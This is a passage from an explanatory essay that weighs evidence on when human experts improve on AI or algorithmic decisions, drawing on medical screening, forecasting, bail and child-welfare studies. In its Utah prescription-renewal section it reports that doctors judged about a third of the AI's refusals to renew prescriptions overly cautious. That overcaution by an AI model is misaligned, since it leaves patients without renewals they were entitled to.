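| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments behind the last figure | 106 | 54 |

The two reviews agree even though they share almost no studies. The loss looks larger with generative AI, but the margins of error overlap, and leaving out eight experiments with unusual results shrinks the loss to 0.20.

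Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how well the AI did alone, so only those can help show whether the people were needed. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the estimated gain may be too high.

In *AutoAnalysis*, dividing the work between person and machine was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. This fits the suggestion in the 2024 review, but experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. They call for controlled experiments to settle the question.

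There is also some doubt about the agents' work. A second AI, from a different company, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and found no wrong numbers. The researchers checked samples of the same size themselves. They call this a sanity check because nobody independent was involved. The review also covers only peer-reviewed studies, and since peer review takes months, many of the experiments probably tested models well behind the best of late 2026.

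### What a stronger machine changes

As a machine improves, an expert has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly overrule. The table shows the results of pairing increasingly accurate machines with the expert from the first example, who overrules half of a machine's errors and a tenth of its right answers.

| Right answers per 1,000, machine alone | Right answers the expert could spoil and still break even | Right answers with this expert |
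|---|---|---|
| 800 | 12.5% | 820 |
| 900 | 5.6% | 860 |
| 950 | 2.6% | 880 |
| 990 | 0.5% | 896 |

The same expert adds 20 right answers to the weakest machine and takes 94 away from the strongest, yet the combined result improves with each row. If the expert alone gets 800 right, a hospital that compares doctors using the software with doctors working alone will see a growing benefit from each new version, and may not notice that the doctors have begun to make the results worse than the software alone would. *AutoAnalysis* similarly reports that people gained more from having the AI where it was stronger than they were.

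Real experts would probably adapt, and overrule a machine less often as it improved. It also matters which errors remain. Experts will catch a larger share of them if a better model mostly eliminates subtle mistakes and leaves the broken-leg cases, where an expert can see a decisive fact that the model lacks. They will catch almost none if the model learns what experts know and fails only on cases that baffle everyone.

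Meehl's example has become weaker. A formula could not account for a broken leg, but a language model that reads the patient's notes would very likely understand what one means. The expert still has an advantage when nobody has written the fact down, because only the expert has spoken to the patient. A hospital can reduce that advantage by recording more, but it would then need people to collect the information, even if it no longer needed them to make the decision.

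### Ten forecasters and ten bots

Forecasting shows how quickly the balance can move. Metaculus, a website where people predict events such as elections and company results, runs contests between its best human forecasters and AI programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the method. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and combines their forecasts into one, usually by taking the median. It does the same for ten professionals. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

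100 × ln(p / q)

where p is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and q is the probability that the professionals gave. If the bots said 60% and the professionals 50%, the bots score about +18. If it was the other way round, they score −18.

| Contest | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
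| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In mid-2025, the professionals were clearly ahead and the bots showed no sign of catching up. By the next contest, in early 2026, the gap had almost closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' remaining lead is so small that, if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal. The spring contest had only 99 shared questions, and its margin of error ran from a bot deficit of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. Four of the ten professionals also still outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

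The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own benchmark, which compares models with people who have outstanding forecasting records.

Metaculus scored the two teams separately, so the contests give H and A but not HA. A tie is nevertheless the situation in which combining them should be easiest. Forecasters don't have to overrule one another, because probabilities can be averaged. If neither side leans consistently too high or too low, giving some weight to the weaker forecaster reduces the average squared error whenever

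ρ < (typical error of the better forecaster) / (typical error of the weaker one)

Again, ρ is the correlation between the two teams' errors. When the teams are equally good, the right-hand side is 1, so an average beats both unless their errors match perfectly. If the bots' typical error fell to half the professionals', including the professionals' forecasts would help only if the correlation were below 0.5. If it fell to a quarter, the correlation would have to be below 0.25. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of research on such combinations, also treats this correlation as important, along with how much people trust the machine.

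A weaker forecaster can still improve a stronger one's predictions. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater built a forecasting system that did worse than prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices imply probabilities. Combining the system's forecasts with the market's did better than the market alone, because the system added information. If bots overtake the professionals by a wide margin, people could likewise improve the bots' forecasts, as long as they still knew something the bots did not.

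## What have studies of doctors working with AI found?

The forecasters and the bots mostly worked from the same public information. Doctors can also examine and question the patient, so they seem likely to keep an advantage over AI. How much of an advantage they keep depends partly on how much of their work the AI takes over. In some studies the AI only offers advice, while in others it makes the decision and no doctor looks at the case.

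### Advice to a doctor who decides

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which doctors had access to GPT-4.

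The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the margin of error on the doctors' gain, from −4 to +8 points, rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The result for GPT-4 alone is also imprecise, since it comes from only three runs through the six cases.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is far behind current models. But the arrival of newer models doesn't explain why the doctors gained so little from a model that gave better answers than they did. One possible reason is that Goh and colleagues had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had to write their own. The doctors may also have dismissed good suggestions. The trial tested neither explanation. In a companion trial with 92 doctors, *Large Language Model Influence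 on Management Reasoning*, GPT-4 did raise scores on questions about managing patients, so the poor result may not apply to all of a doctor's work.

Some of the same researchers then tried to design a better way for doctors and AI to work together. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring but gave GPT-4 fixed instructions, so doctors no longer had to work out what to ask. The AI and the doctor each analysed the case. The AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis, and invited discussion. Of the 70 doctors in the analysis, 27 received the AI's opinion first and 43 answered by themselves before consulting it.

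| | Goh and colleagues | Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone (H) | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with AI (HA) | 76% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if the doctor did |
| AI alone (A) | 92% | 87% |

(The first column gives medians and the second gives averages.)

This time the doctors did better with AI than without it, but the trial provides no evidence that they improved on the AI's own diagnoses. The gap between the doctors with AI and the AI alone could be due to chance, because Everett and colleagues graded only 30 of the AI's own answers.

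The AI may not account for all of the gain over doctors alone. The 75% is the score of the doctors who answered first, before they consulted the AI. When they revised their answers, they had both the AI's opinion and a second chance to think, and no group got a second chance without the AI. Better instructions also may not explain all of the improvement over the earlier trial, since about 39% of the doctors in the new trial used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the old one.

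Having the doctor answer first preserved less of the doctor's independent contribution than one might hope, because the AI tended to copy the doctor's diagnoses, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to disregard them. In a sample of cases where the AI had received the doctor's three diagnoses, its own list included all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not received them. Copying makes the doctor's and the AI's errors overlap more. A hospital could avoid this by having the software analyse the case before anyone types in a diagnosis, and showing the result only after the doctor has answered.

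Consulting the AI raised the doctor's score on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases. In 12 others the score fell, apparently because of the AI's advice.

### Replacing one of two readers

In many European breast cancer screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of about 258,000 screening mammograms, found that the first reader alone caught 63.7% of cancers. Two readers, with a further doctor settling disagreements, caught 73.9% without raising more false alarms. To match that result, a machine replacing the second reader has to raise the detection rate by about ten percentage points.

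The largest test of this is MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, reports its full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

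At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both arms, so the trial tested whether most women need a second radiologist, not whether they need any.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference is not statistically significant. ecancer, a medical news site, nevertheless reported that AI "reduces the rate" of later diagnoses by 12%. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did.

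*AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that an earlier, interim analysis found AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women. A 44% cut leaves 112, so roughly 12 women in 100 had a second reading, ignoring extra discussions of disputed cases. For the other 88, one radiologist read the scans with the software instead of two radiologists reading them. By the trial's measures, most women did not need a second radiologist in practice.

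It is harder to say how much the extra detection helped the women. Detection here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. We can work backwards from the table to the number found at screening:

found at screening = interval cancers × detected share / (1 − detected share)

Screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of about 1.4, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared as interval cancers. Some of the remaining 1.2 would probably have been found after the two years, and finding those early may well have helped. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The interval cancer figures are too imprecise to show how many cancers fall into each group. Somewhat reassuringly, the gain in detection was in invasive cancers and not in the earliest kind, which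 has not spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48).

The evidence on whether screening needs any radiologist at all comes mostly from running software on old mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* did this for 115,973 cases from five screening services. The AI alone caught a larger share of cancers than the first reader, the second reader, or the two with arbitration. Compared with the first reader, it found about two more cancers per 1,000 women (9.33 instead of 7.54) but would have recalled about ten more women per 1,000 for further tests (6.5% instead of 5.5%). Many women would accept the extra recalls for the extra cancers found. However, the study also counted the AI's false-alarm rate as acceptable if it was up to five percentage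 points worse, which in a real programme would mean recalling about 50 more healthy women in every 1,000. A remaining radiologist might be most useful for cutting unnecessary recalls.

### Sending only some cases to a doctor

Most mammograms show no sign of cancer, so the obvious way to save more work is a form of deferral in which no radiologist reads the mammograms that the software rates as lowest risk.

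*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports a test of a commercial AI system on 13,896 past examinations, including 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 305 interval cancers. The system gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. The table shows what would have happened under such a rule, if no radiologist had looked at examinations with scores up to a given limit.

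| Software clears | Examinations without cancer that no radiologist reads | Screen-detected cancers lost, out of 949 |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 24% | 3 (0.3%) |
| Scores 1 to 5 | 58% | 15 (1.6%) |
| Scores 1 to 9 | 91% | 69 (7.3%) |

The rule could also help find more cancers if radiologists took a second look at mammograms that scored 10. The system gave that score, its highest, to 122 of the 305 interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught at the time. If the software cleared scores 1 to 5, radiologists would have to find 15 of those 122, or about one in eight, to make up for the cancers it missed. If it cleared everything below 10, they would have to find 69, or more than half. Finding 15 seems achievable, but finding 69 is doubtful because some interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram, and a radiologist may look at the marked spot and still see nothing wrong.

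These calculations give equal weight to a cancer missed and an extra cancer found. A woman might disagree if a radiologist would have found her cancer but none looked at her mammogram. The study was also retrospective, so radiologists did not actually skip any readings. If they read only high-scoring mammograms, they would see cancer far more often than they do now, and might recall more women as a result.

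The system was no better than a radiologist overall. At the same rate of false alarms as the first reader, it detected 68.3% of cancers, compared with the reader's 68.6%. Deferral could still work because the system made few errors among the cases it scored lowest. A hospital deciding where to set the limit needs to know how many cancers there were at each score, which an average accuracy figure doesn't show.

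### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can prevent blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first system to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinal damage.

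In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on 900 people with diabetes. It identified 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, judged against a specialist centre that used more detailed images. If 1,000 patients were screened at those rates and 100 had more than mild disease, the software would flag 87 of them, miss 13, and wrongly flag about 84 of the other 900. Everyone flagged would go to an eye specialist, who would see 171 people instead of 1,000. So even an "autonomous" system makes the final decision only on negative results, and the main danger is to the 13 patients it wrongly clears.

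The trial did not measure how well ordinary doctors would have done with the same patients. But for many patients, the alternative to the machine is no examination. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI examination at their diabetes clinic or the usual referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, all of the first group had been examined, compared with 22% of the second. If those rates held for patients with the disease, even a perfect eye doctor would find only 22% of cases, because the other patients wouldn't turn up. A machine that detects 87% of cases would find far more. The trial was small and young people rarely have advanced disease, so the exact figures may not carry over to adults. But when patients have trouble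 reaching a doctor, requiring one leaves some of them unexamined, and a comparison of accuracy alone omits this.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system made by Doctronic to renew a prescription. Prescribing normally requires a licence, but according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its professional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract.

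The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits Doctronic's AI to renewing drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, and bars it from handling controlled substances or changing a treatment. Doctronic chose about 190 common drugs and left out injections. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to tell users that they are dealing with AI, report monthly on how often doctors agree with the AI, and report any harm the company learns of. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, notes in its summary of the pilot that pharmacists can also refer a renewal to a Doctronic doctor.

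Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah reduces doctors' involvement in three phases. In phase one, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the AI's decisions take effect and doctors check them afterwards. Healthesystems describes a review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* mentions a 10% sample. Phase three relies on random checks. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, so doctors were still reviewing every renewal in this famous example of autonomous prescribing.

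Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor looked at the case when the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 69% of these refusals and called the rest overly cautious.

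Out of 100 requests, the first doctor hesitated over about six that the AI would have approved, and about two remained in doubt after the second opinion. Doctors would have approved about nine that the AI turned down. Doctronic's own doctors judged the AI too cautious more often than too willing to approve. The state has started an independent review.

These figures measure how often doctors agreed with the AI, not how safe it was. The reviewers saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, and doctors who had decided independently might have agreed less often. A second doctor was consulted only when the first hesitated, which could only raise the approval figure. A better test would have doctors decide a random sample of requests without knowing the AI's answer, then compare their disagreements with the AI to their disagreements with one another.

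After about three months, Utah's office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is the record of the AI with a doctor checking it, and can't show what would happen without the doctor. Phase one is also small, with 250 patients according to Healthesystems. If a system seriously harmed 1.2% of patients, the chance of seeing no harm in 250 of them would be

(1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

so even a perfect record leaves room for a harm rate of about 1%. A perfect record over 1,250 patients, the total for the first two phases, would bring that limit down to about 0.24%. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

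The AI may also miss a new diagnosis or a drug from another doctor if the patient forgets to mention it. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's health record, and compared the advantages with the information that doctors routinely have when they renew prescriptions. That is the right comparison for judging practical necessity. If busy doctors often renew without opening the full record, the AI should not have to meet a higher standard, unless the doctors' standard is itself too low.

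Many doctors object to the pilot. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board called for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions. None of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. These concerns are reasonable, but neither side has the data to settle them. A trial could randomly assign patients to AI or ordinary renewals and count both harmful prescriptions and gaps in treatment, since a patient who waits a week for a doctor's approval may go without the drug.

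In October Utah approved three more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne, further refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that all three could eventually operate without human review. A first prescription is a larger step than a renewal, because no doctor has yet made the diagnosis or chosen the drug.

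### Do the benefits depend on doctors staying in control?

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025 and counted 121 of them (86%) as reporting positive findings. They conclude that benefits appear most likely when AI handles limited parts of a task and "clinicians retain responsibility for judgement". This does not establish that AI in medicine works only if doctors stay in control.

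Strong and colleagues looked for studies in which people and AI worked together, so nearly all of the studies involved a clinician. A clinician's involvement therefore can't explain why some studies had better results than others.

The natural comparison for doctors working with AI is the AI alone. Of the 88 studies of diagnosis, 67 compared doctors with and without AI, and 36 of those also reported the AI's results alone. Strong and colleagues count positive findings without separating teams that beat the AI from teams that beat only the unaided doctor. Everett and colleagues' trial would therefore count as a success for collaboration, although the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors using it. The review cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies that found that complementarity was uncommon.

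"Positive" also covers faster work and users' acceptance of the software, not only better decisions. Only 76 of the 121 positive studies compared people with AI against people alone. The rest used interviews, surveys or other designs, which can show that doctors liked a system but not that their decisions improved. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of decision support and found that the tools sometimes improved decisions and sometimes didn't, often for unclear reasons.

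Strong and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and warn against reading the 86% as a measure of effectiveness. They also found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them. Thirteen papers held that the clinician remains responsible. That is a requirement in principle, but the headline presents it as a finding about what works.

### Why simulated cases may not predict results for patients

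Much of this evidence comes from doctors reading written cases on a screen. Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not justify using AI to diagnose patients without a doctor, because clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in each case. Someone had already questioned and examined the patient, decided which tests to run, and recorded any unusual fact that mattered. A high score shows that the AI can reason from well-chosen facts, but not that it would have collected them.

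Doctors also behave differently in a study. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared radiologists' readings of the same 758 mammograms in ordinary screening and in a later experiment. Half of these mammograms came from women with cancer, whereas fewer than one in 100 do in ordinary screening.

| | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
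| Ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The radiologists suspected cancer much more readily in the experiment than they would in a real programme. If they behaved that way in a real programme, they would recall about a third of all healthy women. They probably expected more cancers because the experiment included more, and no one would have a biopsy because of a false alarm in an experiment.

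Within the experiment, AI seemed to make radiologists miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. But compared with radiologists' results in ordinary screening, those using AI seemed to find more cancers and raise more false alarms. Without the ordinary screening results, the experiment would have given a misleading idea of what AI would change in practice.

Simulations can also exaggerate AI's lead over doctors. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies. In experiments, the AI distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better than radiologists did, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.81. When researchers compared it with the decisions radiologists had made in real screening, the two were about equal. The written-case trials may overstate GPT-4's lead too, though nobody has compared it with the decisions doctors made in those cases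 in real practice.

A correct diagnosis helps only if it changes the patient's care. An AI that spots more strokes won't save anyone if the hospital has no specialist free to treat them. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions in Strong and colleagues' review, four measured what happened to patients, such as asthma attacks or deaths. The Swedish trial is valuable partly because its researchers followed women for two years after their mammograms and could count the cancers that both the radiologists and the software had missed.

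## Do judges, caseworkers and recruiters improve on the machine's advice?

The Swedish screening trial could count missed cancers because they came to light later, whatever the radiologist had decided. Courts, employers and child protection agencies have more trouble counting their mistakes. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

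### Estimating what nobody saw

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Judges often get a risk score, based on things like age and criminal record, with a recommendation to release or detain. To compare the judge's decisions with these recommendations, we need to know how many of the people recommended for release would miss a court date or get arrested again if released. But the judge jailed some of those people, so we can't observe what they would have done.

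Comparing judges with a risk score gives the wrong answer if the comparison leaves out jailed defendants. Suppose a judge notices signs of danger that the score ignores, and correctly jails some low-scoring defendants. The low-scoring defendants who go home are then unusually safe, so the judge's decisions make the score look more accurate than it is.

Researchers get around this by using the court rota. In many courts, the judge who hears a case depends on the shift, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. In an invented example, strict judges release 80% of the defendants whom a score marks for release, and 11% of those released commit misconduct. Lenient judges release 90%, and the rate is 12%. If the trend continues, a court that followed the score and released the whole group would see a rate of 13%. The estimate is more reliable when some judges release nearly everyone,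 because researchers then don't have to extend the trend far.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used near-random assignment, among other methods, to estimate what an algorithm could have achieved. In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Both figures are best cases, and they compare an algorithm with judges rather than measuring how well judges do when they can see a score and overrule it.

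Unseen outcomes can also distort the score itself, because its developers know only what released defendants did. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the assignment of judges in New York City to correct for this. Their corrected algorithms predicted misconduct more accurately and no longer treated defendants with the same potential for misconduct differently by race.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

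Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that came before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Lenient judges tend to see more misconduct simply because they release more people, so the study measured each judge's effect as

judge's misconduct rate − misconduct rate if the score had picked the same number of people to release

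The judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. About 90% of them did worse than the score. On average, their choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Without the rota, the data would be consistent with any share of underperforming judges from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The averages suggest how this could happen. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If everyone had gone home, the estimated rate is 14.7%. The rate x among the people they jailed would then have to satisfy

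0.83 × 15.9% + 0.17 × x = 14.7%

which makes x about 9%. On this estimate, the people in jail were safer than the people at home. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, and since the jailed group is small, that becomes about six points for x. The claim that most judges did worse than chance is therefore much shakier than the claim that they did worse than the score.

The other 10% of judges beat the score. A judge's results in the first half of their cases helped to predict their results in the second half, so this wasn't just luck. The better judges overruled the score about as often as the others, and the defendants they overruled it for looked similar on paper. Experience, sex, race and political party made no clear difference. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but with so many traits tested on 62 people, one such finding could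 easily be chance.

The better judges seem to differ from the weaker ones in how they use private information, meaning facts available to the decision-maker but not included in the score. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants just after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, even though that arrest is no evidence about the next defendant. Kleinberg and colleagues' 2017 working paper had similarly concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal.

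These judges had little chance to spot a rare but decisive fact that the score missed, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. The hearing took place by video, lasted less than five minutes and seldom included a question to the defendant. The report did contain some facts that the score left out, such as a description of the charges. Judges who questioned defendants at length might do better, or they might react to more irrelevant information.

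### Better at ranking, worse at deciding

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these results. For *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) showed a judge a risk score's recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. The judge had to choose between requiring cash bail and releasing the person without a deposit. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but the judge's error rate didn't change. Automatically following either the score or a language model would have produced worse decisions than the judge's.

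The two studies measure different things, which makes them easier to reconcile. Angelova and colleagues compared how well judges and an algorithm rank defendants by risk, holding the number of releases constant. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated an algorithm's recommendations as given, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool can rank people well and still make more mistakes than a judge if its cut-off is too strict.

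In an invented example, 15 of 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released without conditions.

| | People who must pay bail | Would have committed misconduct | Needless bail | Misconduct not foreseen | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 10 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Tool, at its own cut-off | 30 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Tool, at the judge's rate | 10 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 17 |

The tool is better at picking out risky people, but a court that followed its recommendations would make more errors than the judge does. Changing the cut-off would fix this without a judge. The cut-off may not fully explain the Dane County result, because the experiment covered only one judge, who may simply have been good. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions*, a 2025 paper, raises another doubt by arguing that the design of such an experiment can itself affect how a judge responds to the score.

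### Managers who overrule a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The sample included 300,000 hires, according to *Who's better at making hiring decisions, job tests or managers* (2015), a news report on the work. Managers learned whether each applicant was in the top, middle or bottom group, and the firms encouraged but didn't require them to use the result.

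NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* reports that people hired with the test stayed in the job about 15% longer. Managers could make exceptions, such as hiring someone the test placed in the middle group ahead of an applicant it placed in the top group. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions made worse hires on average. If these managers had known something useful that the test missed, their exceptions should have improved their hires.

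Comparing managers in this way avoids the mistake of judging exceptions only by how the people hired turned out. A person hired as an exception might do well and still have been the wrong choice, because the applicant the manager passed over might have stayed longer.

Mitchell Hoffman, one of the researchers, suspects that managers are overconfident about how much they can learn about applicants. That fits the results, but length of stay is a narrow measure of a good hire. A manager might prefer someone who works quickly and leaves after a year to someone slow who stays for three, and a researcher looking only at length of stay couldn't distinguish that preference from a mistake.

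### When the score was wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection staff who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. The highest-risk cases are flagged, and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

For a time, a software fault made the tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen for 11,802 hotline reports. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake.

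Workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Of the families investigated in that range, more than half of those whose score was too low turned out to need services, compared with 15% of the others.

Unlike the faulty tool, the workers had information from the call itself and could still look up the correct records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would catch as many errors. The study shows that people can protect a system against incorrect scores, but not that they improve on correct ones, since it treats the correct score as the right answer.

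### Racial gaps in investigations

In 2022, Cheng and colleagues examined the same county's decisions for racial disparity. After the county supplied corrected data, they repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the share of reported children whom the county investigated, and the share it would have investigated if the tool had decided alone.

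| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Workers kept the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children far below what the tool alone would have produced. Part of the difference arises because using the tool alone would have led to more investigations of children of both races, which leaves room for a larger gap. But Black children would still have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, compared with 16% when workers decided.

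A smaller gap isn't necessarily a better result, because it could mean that workers missed Black children who were in danger. The accuracy figures don't settle this. In the original data, the tool alone was right more often than the workers who used it (51.0% against 46.5%), but in the corrected data the workers were right more often (50.4% against 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also point out that the comparison scores workers on outcomes they don't try to predict.

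### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) used a better measure, hospital records of injured children, which are kept whether or not anyone has investigated the family. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to visit. The study randomly assigned 4,681 children to have a risk score made available to the team or withheld. The score estimated the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years.

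Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse and neglect also fell, and the evidence for that drop is a little stronger.

The teams achieved this by becoming better at recognising which children were safe, since the children they chose not to investigate had fewer of these hospital visits afterwards. They weren't following the score, because they investigated no more families than before, and no more of the high-scoring ones. Their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score summed up a family's long history and left the team more time to consider the new report, which the score didn't take into account.

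This is good evidence that the machine helped the people, but weaker evidence that the people improved on the machine. The law didn't allow a group in which the score decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how the score would have done by itself, using assumptions that favoured it. Teams with the score still did better than the score alone unless investigations were implausibly effective, but the difference could be due to chance.

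The teams' advantage also depended on what the tool could read. Its designers gave it only past records, partly because the text of new reports never reached the servers where it ran. A language model could now read the caller's report as well. Whether the teams would still add anything to such a system is a separate question, and people are needed in practice only if they improve on the best substitute available.

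### What makes an override worth having

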